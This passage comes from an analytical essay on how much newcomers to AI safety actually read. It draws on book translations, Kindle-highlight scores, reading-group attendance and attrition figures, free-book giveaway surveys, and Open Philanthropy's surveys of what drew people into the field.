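Seven translations of *If Anyone Builds It* were out by the end of June 2026. In March, MIRI (2026) listed Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian translations and gave March and April release dates for Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese. By 30 June, when MIRI published *Announcing* (2026), the Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions had appeared, as had a Korean one. MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year.

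These editions are good evidence of commercial interest, since a publisher has to pay for translation and printing before selling any copies. They also matter for access, because most introductory courses and forum posts are in English, and a Bulgarian or Korean edition may be the first long treatment that some people can read comfortably. MIRI has not given sales figures for any of them.

The Atlas is at a much earlier stage. In its 2025 application, the team made professional translation dependent on funding. The lower two funding levels, €47,000 and €94,000, included none. At €134,000, the team would pay for a Chinese translation, its highest priority. At the top level of €183,000, the application's summary includes five professional translations, but its detailed plan covers three languages. Volunteers had also offered to help with French, German and Portuguese.

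There is no sign that a full translation followed. In July 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, still listed English as the only language of the Atlas, the textbook by Grey and colleagues, though the listing may have been out of date. Readers can also translate the web pages themselves with a browser or a chatbot. The Atlas team considered AI tools good enough for basic translations but not reliable for high-quality ones. Anyone who reads the Atlas this way would appear in the analytics as a visitor to the English site.

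### Guessing completion from Kindle highlights

Sales and page visits don't show how far people read. The best-known attempt to find out is Jordan Ellenberg's index of Kindle highlights. He explained in WDIY's *Tracking The World's Famous Most Unread Books* (2014) that he named it the Hawking Index after Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*. Hawking's book has sold more than 10 million copies and, according to The Conversation, has a reputation as the most unread book ever.

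Amazon shows the five passages that Kindle readers have highlighted most often in each book. Ellenberg averaged their page numbers and divided the result by the book's length to get a score. If the five passages in a 400-page book fall on pages 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16, the average is page 10 and the score is 2.5 per cent.

These scores come from Ellenberg's 2014 article, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* and Futility Closet's *The Hawking Index* (2021).

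| Book | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *The Goldfinch* | Novel | 98.5% |
| *Catching Fire* | Novel | 43.4% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | Novel | 28.3% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | Novel | 25.9% |
| *Flash Boys* | Nonfiction | 21.7% |
| *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* | Nonfiction | 2.4% |
| *Hard Choices* | Memoir | 1.9% |

A score doesn't measure the share of the book that a typical reader finished. If everyone read to the end and the popular passages were spread evenly, the score would be about 50 per cent, so *Catching Fire* may have lost hardly any readers. *The Goldfinch* scores 98.5 per cent because its most popular passages are nearly all on the last few pages. That suggests that plenty of people reached those pages, but not that they read twice as much of the book as readers of *Catching Fire* did.

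Five passages is also a very small sample. In the 400-page example, moving one highlight from page 16 to page 384 would raise the score from 2.5 to about 21 per cent, even if readers behaved the same way. The score depends as much on where authors put their most quotable lines as on where readers stop. Nonfiction writers often state their main claims in the introduction, so nonfiction will tend to score lower than novels even when people finish both.

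The index would work especially badly for a textbook. The first chapter of the Center for AI Safety's book is an overview of catastrophic risks and the last is about governance, and each takes up about a tenth of the pages. The score would be below 10 per cent if most people read only the first chapter and above 90 per cent if most read only the last, even though they would have read about the same amount in either case.

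Ellenberg's scores date from the summer of 2014, when *Superintelligence* was just coming out, so they can't show how far people get in the popular books on AI safety. Someone could calculate a score for the Kindle edition of any of these books today. A very high score would at least show that some readers reached the end, but a low one would mean little, especially for a book that states its conclusion at the start.

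### Who the readers are

The counts show that long works on AI safety are easy to get, often free and in several languages, and that at least one has attracted wide public interest. They provide almost no evidence about whether the people buying, downloading or viewing these works are newcomers. MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It* for decision-makers and the general public, not to train researchers, and reports that several members of Congress found it valuable. If the book sold 50,000 copies and 1 per cent of buyers were newcomers, 500 newcomers bought it. If the share was 20 per cent, 10,000 did, as many as BlueDot Impact says it has trained since 2022. The sales data do not favour either percentage, and knowing the right one would not show how many of those newcomers read past the first chapter.

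## Whether course participants do the assigned reading

Course organisers can tell more about whether people read than publishers can, because they meet their readers every week. Their reports suggest that most people who stay on a course do the required reading and skip most of the optional reading. But in most programmes between a quarter and a half of participants leave before the end, and many student organisers no longer expect anyone to read at home.

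### Reading at home or in the meeting

In 2024, organisers of 13 university AI safety groups pooled what they had learned. Thirteen current or prospective organisers from nine universities met online in June, and over the next two months seven groups wrote short documents about their experience. In August, about 15 organisers at a workshop voted on claims from those documents.

Nine organisers agreed with the claim that participants should do the readings during sessions, two disagreed, and nobody asked to discuss it. Supporters' main reason was that many participants don't read thoroughly at home. They also thought that people remember a text better if they discuss it straight away, and that it helps when everyone knows the others have read it. They preferred printed copies, which people can write on and read without being tempted to open another tab.

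The vote shows what organisers believed, and nobody measured how much their participants read. Each person voted individually, so several votes may have come from the same group. Still, these organisers had watched discussions succeed or fail depending on whether people had prepared, and they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. They thought a large share of groups, perhaps most, still set reading for home.

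Some groups have participants do the reading during meetings. The Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) splits each two-hour meeting equally between reading and discussion, as does the group's later policy programme. AI Safety UCI (2026), a group at the University of California, Irvine, offers an hour and a half to two hours of reading and discussion, with dinner, and expects no reading beforehand.

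By contrast, an organiser at the University of Buenos Aires found that most participants read the material before class, but almost nobody did the exercises. The group now splits at the start of each session so that people who have done the work can go straight to open questions while the others hear a short summary. This arrangement suggests that more than one or two people come unprepared. A faculty member attended most of the sessions, which may have encouraged students to read.

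Reading during sessions takes time from discussion and limits how much a course can cover. One organiser tried it with about 40 people over two rounds of an introductory course on effective altruism. People who read during the session wished they had read at home and had more time to talk. People who were supposed to read at home often came unprepared and wished they could read in the session. The organiser ended up preferring home reading for accessible texts and in-session reading for technical ones. That would favour reading a technical textbook in the session, even though there is less time for it there than at home.

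### How much people read

In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran a virtual seminar on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). The 168 participants met in groups of about five for seven weeks and had about two hours of reading a week. On the feedback form, they reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the programme, including an hour and a half of discussion. That left 3.3 hours, more than enough for the set reading.

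But only 83 people filled in the form. One of them had spent 85 hours on the programme and had read all the core texts and 90 per cent of the optional ones. People that keen are more likely than most to answer a survey, so the true average was probably lower.

AIS Collab Germany, the German branch of AI Safety Collab, told participants to expect two to three hours of work a week. Participants reported an average of about 135 minutes of preparation in winter 2023 and 145 minutes in summer 2024. Only about 18 of 63 participants reported their time in the first round and 8 of 60 in the second, so the averages show that some people did the work but not that most did.

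BlueDot Impact interviewed people on its June 2024 alignment course and found that almost everyone did all the mandatory readings each week, often because they felt committed to their group or to BlueDot. Few did the optional readings, and many looked for other material online instead. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out, but none of them replied, so the finding applies only to people who were still on the course in week ten.

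Even those people did the reading in different ways. Some read the text and took notes. Others listened to an audio version while exercising, or looked for a video on the same subject. Most used AI to explain difficult material, usually by uploading a paper to a chatbot and asking for simpler language. People who took the items out of order tended to start with whatever looked shortest or easiest, which would seldom be a long chapter.

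BlueDot also asked its interviewees to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. They had studied it about eight weeks earlier. Most gave an accurate but vague account, and few could describe the steps in detail. Most had evidently learned the main idea, but the interviews can't show whether they learned it from the readings, the discussions or a chatbot.

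BlueDot's course website has the closest thing to a reading log, since participants mark each item as complete. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that fewer than about 20 people marked most of the optional items, but noted that people might read an optional item without marking it. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) also reports participants' complaints that the website lost some of their marks.

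Jones gives ratings for the core readings but no completion rate. Participants rated core items 6,118 times, with an average of 4.35 out of 5. That many ratings shows that the core readings had an audience, but neither a rating nor a click on "complete" shows how far someone read. To measure that, an organiser would need to record which pages people opened and for how long.

### Who is still there at the end

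People who drop out of a course are unlikely to finish the assigned reading, although a few may carry on alone. The table shows how many participants each programme kept, which gives a rough upper limit on how many finished the reading.

| Programme | People counted | Share who stayed, and how the organisers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge seminar, 2021 | 168 accepted | 71% came to at least three-quarters of discussions |
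| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | 104 graduates and dropouts | 61% graduated |
| AI Safety Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 63 who came at least once | 48% completed |
| AI Safety Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 60 who came at least once | 63% completed |
| BlueDot alignment, March 2023 | All participants | 44% came to the last taught session |
| BlueDot alignment, March 2024 | All participants | 74% came to the last taught session |
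| BlueDot alignment, June 2024 | All participants | 67% came to the eighth session |

The percentages depend on who counts as a participant. Of the 118 people who applied to AI Safety Collab Germany in winter 2023, 55 never came to a session. The 30 people who completed the course were 48 per cent of those who came at least once, but 25 per cent of applicants. Attendance fell from about 90 per cent to about 40 per cent by the eighth week. More people completed the course than came to the last session, so participants could evidently miss some weeks, and perhaps some of the reading, and still finish.

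The same issue probably explains why CeSIA reports both 236 and more than 300 participants for AI Safety Collab. AIS Collab Germany recorded that 312 people were accepted for spring 2025 and 236 were placed in groups. The organisers had not yet added attendance or completion figures for that round.

BlueDot's figures also vary a little. Jones gives 74 per cent for the last taught session of the March 2024 course, while BlueDot Impact's review of the June course gives 71 per cent for March. If about 70 per cent of participants reached the end and almost all of them did the core reading, roughly two-thirds of those who started did the final week's reading. That is a good result for a free course that people fit around work or study, but it is the most favourable estimate because it relies on what interviewees said they had read.

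There is little sign that reading made people drop out. The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week summer programme mostly for undergraduates, lost 41 students. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 13 gave personal, family or health reasons and 12 wanted to spend the time on other things. Only 8 found the content, which included programming assignments as well as reading, harder or more time-consuming than expected. Some students had assumed that the organisers were exaggerating when they asked for 30 to 40 hours a week.

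### Volunteers and university students

Jones compares BlueDot's attendance with typical completion rates for eight-week online courses (2 to 15 per cent) and typical attendance at university tutorials (about 30 to 60 per cent). BlueDot does better than both, but it selects its participants, while large online courses often let anyone enrol, and it gives each participant a small group that will notice if they are missing. Neither baseline measures reading, since a student can attend a tutorial without having done the reading.

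Students on a university course have more reason to stay than volunteers do, but they may still skim. Harvard (2025) asked students to evaluate Barak's graduate course on AI safety, which assigns papers and posts. Of the 65 students, 32 reported how long they worked outside class, and the median was five hours a week. One student recommended assigning excerpts because 150 or more pages of reading made people start skimming early. At two minutes a page, 150 pages would take five hours, as long as the median respondent spent on all work outside class, including projects. Another student told future students they could skim the readings or study them in depth.

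Most students rated the materials highly, so those who skimmed may have thought the main points were enough rather than disliked the readings. A grade or a course requirement can keep such students enrolled, whereas a volunteer who falls behind can leave without penalty. Some people who would skim the readings in a university course will therefore drop out of a fellowship instead.

Volunteers might read more willingly than students because they chose the subject. But nearly all the people BlueDot interviewed were already very busy, and one had arranged with a manager to spend a day a week on the course. We would need data on both groups to know whether volunteers read more or less than students.

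Keen volunteers also skim. *We did AGISF's 8-week course in 3 days. Here's how it went* describes how, in June 2022, between three and six people at a time worked through seven weeks of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course in three days. They spent about two hours reading for each hour of discussion. They skimmed and didn't understand everything deeply, but everyone reported getting what they wanted from the weekend. Skimming a selection of articles may be sensible for people who want an overview.

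### What gets people to read

People seem to prepare more when someone will notice whether they have. In the 2021 seminar, many skipped the exercises because facilitators didn't ask about them. BlueDot's participants liked an activity in which each person researched a topic and explained it to someone else in the group. They said it made them do the exercise properly, although one complained that others hadn't researched their topics in much depth.

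Ninell used a similar idea for a reading group in Berkeley in 2022. Each member had a role for one of the week's four or five readings, such as summarising it or preparing questions. Ninell concluded that the roles got people to read and talk, and people slacked off more when everything felt casual. But attendance was optional, and the group largely died out after a retreat at the end of the course.

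ML Safety Scholars gave students a stronger incentive by paying a stipend only to those who completed their work, which included summarising the papers they read and giving a strength and a weakness of each. Of those who graduated, 78 per cent reported spending more than 20 hours a week on the programme. But the stipend also seems to have attracted at least two students who enrolled intending to plagiarise every assignment.

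The same methods can work with a whole book. In 2026, Lens Academy, a non-profit that runs free online courses, built a six-week introduction around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Reflections on Lens Academy*, written by one participant, people on the course finished each chapter by writing down what they could remember before looking back at the text, and then answered questions about it. Each also had a partner who checked every week that they had done the reading.

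This participant wasn't sure at first whether a single book would feel restrictive, but found that it gave the discussions a common thread because each week built on earlier chapters. The founder replied that Lens was happy with the experiment so far but planned to add other resources, and that its other courses used many separate ones. Someone who finishes a course and writes a long appreciation of it has probably read more than most participants. The account shows that newcomers can read a whole book on a short course, but it doesn't show how many do.

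Lens's approach could produce better evidence. According to *We started Lens Academy*, most AI safety education measures whether people have seen the material, while Lens tries to measure whether they can explain and apply it. Lens tracks progress on its platform, and its first trial had 20 students. Copyright kept the book's text off the platform, so Lens can see people's answers about a chapter but not how they read it, a problem that a free online textbook would not have.

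No two of these programmes differ only in the kind of text they assigned, so comparing their completion rates would provide very little evidence about books. Lens used a book, but also partners, memory exercises and an AI tutor, any of which could have made people read more. BlueDot used a reading list and had better-established discussion groups and a selective application process.

AI Safety Collab comes closest to a fair comparison, because it has run similar courses several times. After the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the German organisers recommended using stable materials such as BlueDot's until their own textbook, probably the Atlas, had matured. The programme later adopted the Atlas, but it also grew to several times its earlier size and changed how it formed groups, so a change in completion could have had many causes.

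### Whether a whole book fits

A typical introductory fellowship lasts about seven weeks, with two hours of reading a week. At 30 pages an hour, the speed used earlier for the Atlas, a 500-page textbook takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, or about 2 hours and 23 minutes a week. That is more than the two hours available and leaves no time for articles or exercises.

The result depends on how fast people read and whether they read at home. The table also covers a group that reads for one hour in each of seven meetings.

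| Pages an hour | Time for 500 pages | Pages read at home in 14 hours | Pages read in meetings in 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 hours | 280 | 140 |
| 30 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 420 | 210 |
| 40 | 12 hours 30 minutes | 560 | 280 |

The slower speeds seem more realistic for a technical book. Some participants in BlueDot's March and June 2024 alignment courses complained that readings took longer than estimated, and BlueDot acknowledged that it often underestimated the time needed for technical material. A textbook with equations or unfamiliar terms could easily take three minutes a page.

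A reading list can require as much reading as a book. The introductory course on effective altruism mentioned above required about 300 pages for its first four sessions when people read at home. At that pace, seven weeks would require 525 pages, the length of a large textbook. But it's easier to miss a week with a reading list, because someone who skips three articles on governance can usually still follow the next week's articles on interpretability. Skipping two chapters of a textbook may make the third hard to follow.

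Attendance matters for the same reason. Suppose it falls steadily from 90 to 40 per cent over eight weeks, roughly as it did in Germany in winter 2023. Even if everyone who attends has read everything for that week, participants will read only 65 per cent of the assigned pages on average. The last chapter will have fewer than half as many readers as the first, so an organiser who assigns a whole book in order should not leave the most important chapter until the end.

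For most introductory fellowships, assigning selected chapters makes more sense than assigning a whole book. A group reading 30 pages an hour could cover about three chapters of a 500-page book with eight equal chapters in its meetings, or six with two hours of homework a week. Three well-chosen chapters would still provide a longer continuous explanation than most reading lists do, and would leave room for newer articles on subjects that change quickly.

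Reading a whole textbook is realistic on a longer course. The Center for AI Safety's 2024 course on its textbook ran for nine weeks before the final project, at about five hours a week, or about 45 hours in total. If discussion takes two hours a week, about 27 hours remain for reading and lecture videos, enough for 500 pages even at 20 pages an hour. A short popular book of 250 pages would take a little over eight hours at 30 pages an hour, or less than an hour and a half a week on a six-week course like Lens Academy's.

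Newcomers can also read a book before they join a course, when they have no weekly deadline. Among the 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars, 66 per cent had already read a book on AI safety, while 29 per cent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. The books were probably written for general readers, because the two main textbooks came out later. The graduates were unusually committed, and 90 per cent had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Even so, looking only at assigned reading would miss much of what newcomers read.

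## What happens to books that are given away

Free-book schemes are among the few cases where someone later asked people whether they had read the book. The best-documented schemes gave away *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI safety books. Most people who answered the organisers' surveys said they had read at least part of it, but at least two-thirds of recipients never answered. For AI safety books, organisers have published little beyond how many copies they offered or sent.

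The analogy is closest for popular books such as *The Precipice* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which are also written to persuade general readers. A free textbook takes much more time and effort to read, so fewer people would probably finish it.

### The TikTok giveaway

A Centre for Effective Altruism employee and two collaborators offered free copies of *Doing Good Better* in a series of TikTok videos. The videos had about 150,000 views in total, and 359 people ordered a copy. One video, featuring the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, brought in about 320 of the orders. Most recipients had therefore ordered after seeing a short, funny video, and were probably less committed than people who apply for a course.

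The organisers could survey only 192 of the 359 people, mainly because a fault in the order form stopped about half from agreeing to a follow-up. They offered $10 for answering two questions, even to people who hadn't read the book, and 58 replied. Of these, 35 had read at least some of it.

Of the 58 people who replied, 35 (60 per cent) said they had read at least some of the book and 23 said they had read none. Those 35 are only 10 per cent of everyone who ordered a copy, because the other 301 people didn't reply. From the survey alone, the share of recipients who read any of the book could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of those 301 opened it, to 94 per cent, if all of them read some.

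The organisers applied the 60 per cent to all 359 people and estimated that 216 had read at least some of the book. This assumes that the people who didn't reply were as likely to have read it as those who did, which the organisers themselves called dubious. If the 301 who didn't reply were half as likely to have read it, there would be about 126 readers, or 35 per cent.

It isn't obvious which way the bias ran. People who enjoyed a book are usually more willing to answer questions about it, which would make 60 per cent too high. But the $10 may have appealed most to people who like free things, including those who ordered a free book with no strong wish to read it, in which case 60 per cent could be too low.

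The fault in the form is less worrying than the unanswered emails, because it probably had nothing to do with how keen people were. If it affected people at random, the 192 people the organisers could survey were typical of all 359, and the same calculation for them alone gives a range of 18 to 88 per cent. This is narrower, but still too wide to show whether most recipients opened the book.

### The New Zealand giveaway

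Effective Altruism New Zealand began a larger giveaway of the same book in September 2016. Whittington, Low and Allis analysed the first 250 copies, which took about eight months to give away. The group advertised on Facebook and at talks and conferences, where roughly 30 to 50 per cent of people accepted a copy. To put off anyone who just wanted the book for their shelf, the group told people it expected them to read it and fill in a survey.

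About two months after sending each book, the group emailed an anonymous survey, and 80 people replied. Whittington and colleagues couldn't send reminders, because the survey didn't record who had replied. Of the 78 respondents who answered the question about reading, 42 had finished the book and 23 had read part of it. Some respondents hadn't started yet, so the final number of readers may have been higher.

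A later analysis covered 298 survey responses from January 2017 to December 2019, by which time the group had sent out 1,244 books. It found that 247 people, or 84 per cent of those who answered the question, had read at least part of the book, and about half had read all of it. The results closely match the earlier ones but don't independently confirm them, because both analyses cover the same scheme and probably share some responses.

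The table applies the TikTok calculation to each survey. The lowest figure assumes that none of the people who didn't answer had read the book, and the highest assumes that they all had.

| Survey | Books sent | What recipients reported | Share of those who answered | Lowest possible share of recipients | Highest possible share of recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 359 | Read at least some | 60% | 10% | 94% |
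| New Zealand, first 250 books | 250 | Read at least some | 83% | 26% | 95% |
| New Zealand, 2017–19 | 1,244 | Read at least some | 84% | 20% | 96% |
| New Zealand, first 250 books | 250 | Finished | 54% | 17% | 86% |
| New Zealand, 2017–19 | 1,244 | Finished | About 50% | About 12% | About 88% |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures is the share of recipients who didn't answer. That share was larger for the 1,244 books than for the 250, so the range is wider, even though the later survey had more than three times as many replies. Telephoning 50 randomly chosen people who hadn't replied, until nearly all had answered, would narrow the range a great deal, whereas giving away more books would not.

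Later responses to the New Zealand survey may also overstate how many recipients read the book. Many people were replying that they hadn't read it yet, so after the group had given away more than 900 copies, one organiser planned to tell such people not to fill in the survey and to remind them later. If the group did this, some non-readers are missing from the later responses. The share of readers barely changed between the two analyses, so the effect was probably small.

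A fair guess is that between a third and two-thirds of the New Zealand recipients read part of the book, and fewer finished it. The survey can't establish this, but recipients had asked for the book or accepted it in person, knowing that the group expected them to read it, so it would be surprising if nearly all of those who didn't reply to the survey had ignored it. They probably read it less often than those who replied.

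In the later survey, 245 recipients had also lent or given the book to 227 others in total. The number of readers may therefore be higher than a count of recipients suggests, but nobody surveyed the borrowers.

### Whether the books changed anything

In the later survey of New Zealand recipients, 67 per cent said they did not consider themselves effective altruists before they got the book, and another 20 per cent answered "maybe". The book made 29 per cent reconsider their career path, by their own account. That was roughly 70 people, or 5 to 6 per cent of everyone who received a copy. Someone giving away AI safety books would hope for this kind of effect, though reconsidering a career is much easier than changing it.

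The group could check the survey answers about donations against its own records. They implied that each book sent would lead to NZ$56 a year in extra donations to effective charities, even if people who didn't reply gave nothing extra. The records of the group's charitable trust showed NZ$28 per book in the first year from people who first donated after receiving one. Respondents may have overstated what they would give, or given through other channels. Either way, people's predictions about how a book will affect them are weaker evidence than their later behavior.

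The TikTok organisers made a similar check by comparing the names and email addresses of everyone who had ordered a book with records from the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes. This avoids the non-response bias of a survey but misses people who signed up with different details. They found three matches. One person had applied for an introductory course two months before ordering the book, another applied for the course three months after ordering, and the third applied to a conference within two days of ordering. The organisers suspected that all three were already interested.

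Neither scheme had a comparison group, so neither can show what people would have done without the book. Someone who asks for a book on effective altruism may have been about to join a group or start donating anyway.

A commenter on the later New Zealand analysis proposed a randomised trial to deal with this. Everyone who asked for the book would fill in a survey. Half of them, chosen at random, would get the book immediately, and the rest would get it about three months later. Both groups would fill in another survey just before the second batch of books went out. Because the split was random, any large difference between the groups would probably be due to the book. The commenter also suggested sending half the applicants a book on another subject, such as productivity, provided that the offer didn't mislead them.

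There is no sign that anyone ran either version. The waiting-list version would be fairer to applicants, but it could only detect changes within three months, and moving into AI safety often takes longer. It could also suffer from non-response bias if people still waiting for their book were more willing to answer than people who already had it. Using course applications as the outcome would avoid that problem.

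A trial that used course applications as its outcome would have to be large. If 1 per cent of people on the waiting list applied for a course and 2 per cent of those who had the book did, detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,300 people in each group. The two groups together would be nearly four times the number of people who received a book in New Zealand.

### Free books on AI safety

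People have been giving away popular books on AI safety for years. EA London, a local effective altruism group, handed out *Superintelligence* at its events, along with *Doing Good Better* and books on poverty and careers. It surveyed recipients and concluded that the books seemed to increase engagement, but the survey apparently had no comparison group, and the recipients had already chosen to come to its events. The group later gave books mainly to people it had met one-to-one or who had shown real interest, because it thought these people were more likely to read the books than people attracted by a free book.

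The largest ongoing offer may be from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that help with major world problems. It mails a free book to anyone who joins its newsletter, and *The Precipice* is one of the four choices. According to the newsletter's page, its community has more than 500,000 people, but many of them will have joined without ordering a book, and those who ordered could choose a book that has little to do with AI.

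The offer attracts some people who just want something free. 80,000 Hours tries not to fulfil orders that seem to come from websites listing free goods, and it has paused the scheme when it received far more orders than it expected. During one giveaway, someone from 80,000 Hours predicted that cancellations would rise early on because some people had subscribed only to get the book.

80,000 Hours' published figures are about the newsletter and people's careers. Subscribers open 20 to 35 per cent of the newsletters, and 80,000 Hours estimated from past data that about 1 in 300 subscribers had made a significant change to their career plans. It doesn't know how far the newsletter caused those changes, and the estimate includes subscribers who never ordered a book. Since 80,000 Hours has the email addresses of people who order *The Precipice*, it could ask a random sample of them how much of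 the book they had read.

The publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* led to several more offers. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) invited reading groups to apply for support, which could include free copies and help finding facilitators. In 2026, MIRI offered 1,000 free Amazon e-books and encouraged people to send them to friends. MIRI has not published what share of recipients read the book under either offer.

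Reading groups can more easily find out whether people read the free books they receive. Helsinki Rationalish's *Reading Groups on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* announced six weeks of meetings with a limited number of free copies. The facilitators could easily record who had kept up with the reading. But people who commit to six meetings are likely to read more than people who order a free book online, so the results would not apply to books sent by post.

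Individuals have given books away too. *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee* offers a popular book on the risks of superintelligent AI to anyone who wants it, and says funding is available for local groups to hand out more. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of gifting the 80000 Hours book*, hazza (2026) describes buying careers books for four friends and arranging to meet each of them, which went much better than hazza expected. A friend who hands over a book in person can ask about it later, but four friends are too few to show how well this usually works.

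The most ambitious scheme is Russian and mainly gives away Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* rather than a book on AI safety. Mikhail Samin crowdfunded a print run of 21,000 copies and has sent many of them to winners of international and Russian school competitions in mathematics and science. About 250 of the first 400 winners also asked for *Human Compatible*, which is good evidence that many of these students were curious about AI safety, but not that they read the book.

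Samin (2025) reports in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR* that the organisers could email about 1,500 recipients by January 2025. The only follow-up had been an email about a fellowship to some recipients who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows. Samin thought AI safety researchers should contact the most promising recipients, but had no time to do it.

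The organisers have since collected feedback, and in May 2026 *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* reported that more than half of the people who rated the novel gave it 10 out of 10. Like the Atlas team's chapter ratings, these scores don't show how many people gave up reading.

The organisers also bought 1,500 copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Russian and emailed 1,700 competition winners who had already received the novel to offer them a copy. Within days, they had sent out 173 printed copies and 43 e-books, enough for about 13 per cent of the winners they emailed. More may have asked later. This is a rare measure of how many people accept a free AI safety book offered to them directly. Asking the same people a few months later how far they got would show how many went on to read it. Some researchers remember being handed a book as students, but their memories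 can't show how many other students didn't read theirs.

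## Surveys of what brought people into the field

Few people name a book when asked what led them to work on AI risk. They more often name a student group, a careers organisation or someone they met. The main exceptions are the writers Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose work respondents have rated as highly as that of organisations.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys by two organisations. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people in 2020 and 2023, partly to decide what to fund. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys people in effective altruism. None of these surveys is limited to AI safety, and only those by Rethink Priorities list books as a separate answer.

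### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy sent its 2020 survey to 242 people and 217 replied, a response rate of about 90 per cent. The free-book schemes heard from at most a third of recipients, so non-response bias is a much smaller problem in this survey. A $200 payment probably helped, since the survey took around three hours.

The bigger problem is that invitations were based on recommendations from advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and EA community-building. The advisers recommended people whose careers they expected to do unusual good for the long-term future. They favoured people who had come to their attention since mid-2017 and who knew EA ideas or the community well enough not to find the questions strange. A machine learning researcher who had read *Superintelligence* and started safety work without ever meeting anyone from EA would probably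 not have been invited.

The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed anything since the age of 11 that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background, and then chose the four most important. The instructions gave "a particular book/blog/article" as an example of what might have mattered in their teens, so even the open questions came with a mention of books. The same sentence also mentioned friends, hobbies and events.

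Respondents next saw a list of 34 organisations, bodies of written work and places for discussion, and said how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. An item marked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" got the average of −1 and 3, which is 1 point. Respondents then named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

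Under this scoring, one person whom a book helped a lot counts as much as ten whom it helped slightly, and each respondent could use the top rating only three times. A book that helped many people slightly could therefore score below one that helped a few people a lot. That may be the right way to value books, but 5 points for the top rating would have been about as easy to defend as 10.

Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that organisations were credited with 60 to 70 per cent of the impact across the 34 items, content (books, articles and blogs) with 20 to 30 per cent, and discussion groups and forums with 10 to 20 per cent. The top group included the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about helping the poor inspired much of EA. It also included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, and the Future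 of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom ran.

Content's share falls to about 15 per cent when the comparison includes conversations with particular people. Organisations then account for about 40 per cent, particular people 30 per cent, and groups and forums 10 per cent. These figures come from the open question about the four most important influences.

The 15 per cent figure excludes most of the answers to that question. Respondents gave 867 answers, and about 62 per cent were neither a particular person nor one of the 34 items. Many of these were things like a supportive family, an open mind or "the EA community". Content made up 15 per cent of the other 38 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the answers.

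| What the total includes | Share for content |
|---|---|
| Organisations, content, groups and forums | 20 to 30% |
| The same, plus particular people | About 15% |
| All 867 answers | About 6% |

Six per cent of the 867 answers is about 50, so if nobody listed two works, a little under a quarter of respondents put a piece of writing among their top four influences. The true figure may be slightly higher, because a book that wasn't on the list of 34 would have been counted in the 62 per cent. It can't be much higher, since Open Philanthropy found no unlisted item connected with EA that many people named. The closest was *Wait But Why*, a popular blog that was important to only a few respondents.

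### First contact and later influence

Open Philanthropy also asked how people first came across EA or related ideas, which here include Bostrom's work on threats to humanity. About 4 per cent (nine people) did so in a school or university class, and fewer did so through Bostrom's writing. Yet Bostrom's works were among the strongest influences overall. The most likely explanation is that most people read Bostrom after something else had caught their interest.

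Some respondents read about Bostrom's argument without reading his book. Several named the blog *Wait But Why* as their introduction, which had published a long post on superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Their responses count toward the blog in the survey, although the post might not have existed without the book.

Some answers also involved both a book and a friend. Rose read every answer and decided which source to credit. If a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the respondent then read all of it and moved on to LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. Another person played some part in 36 per cent of first contacts, about ten percentage points more than the share Rose credited to a personal contact. A different coder could reasonably have credited friends instead of books in some of those cases.

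The survey is also old. On average, respondents first heard of these ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* and *The Alignment Problem* came out later, so respondents had little chance to report them. Among the popular books on AI, the survey mainly measured the influence of *Superintelligence*.

### What a list of options does to the answers

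Showing respondents a list changed the ranking considerably. Local EA groups fell from first, or a tie for first with 80,000 Hours, to fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th to first or second, but it advised readers mostly to ignore this result because it was running the survey and knew who the respondents were.

Rose checked 50 respondents' answers in detail and found that about 20 per cent contradicted themselves. These respondents named an organisation, work or forum among their four most important influences of any kind, but when they picked their top three from the list, they left it out and included something that hadn't been among those four.

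This may be because a list reminds people of things they had forgotten, such as a book they read eight years ago. A list can also lead people to answer an easier question, whether they like something rather than whether it helped them. A respondent who admires Bostrom might tick the box for that reason. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell which effect was larger and recommended giving its four measures equal weight.

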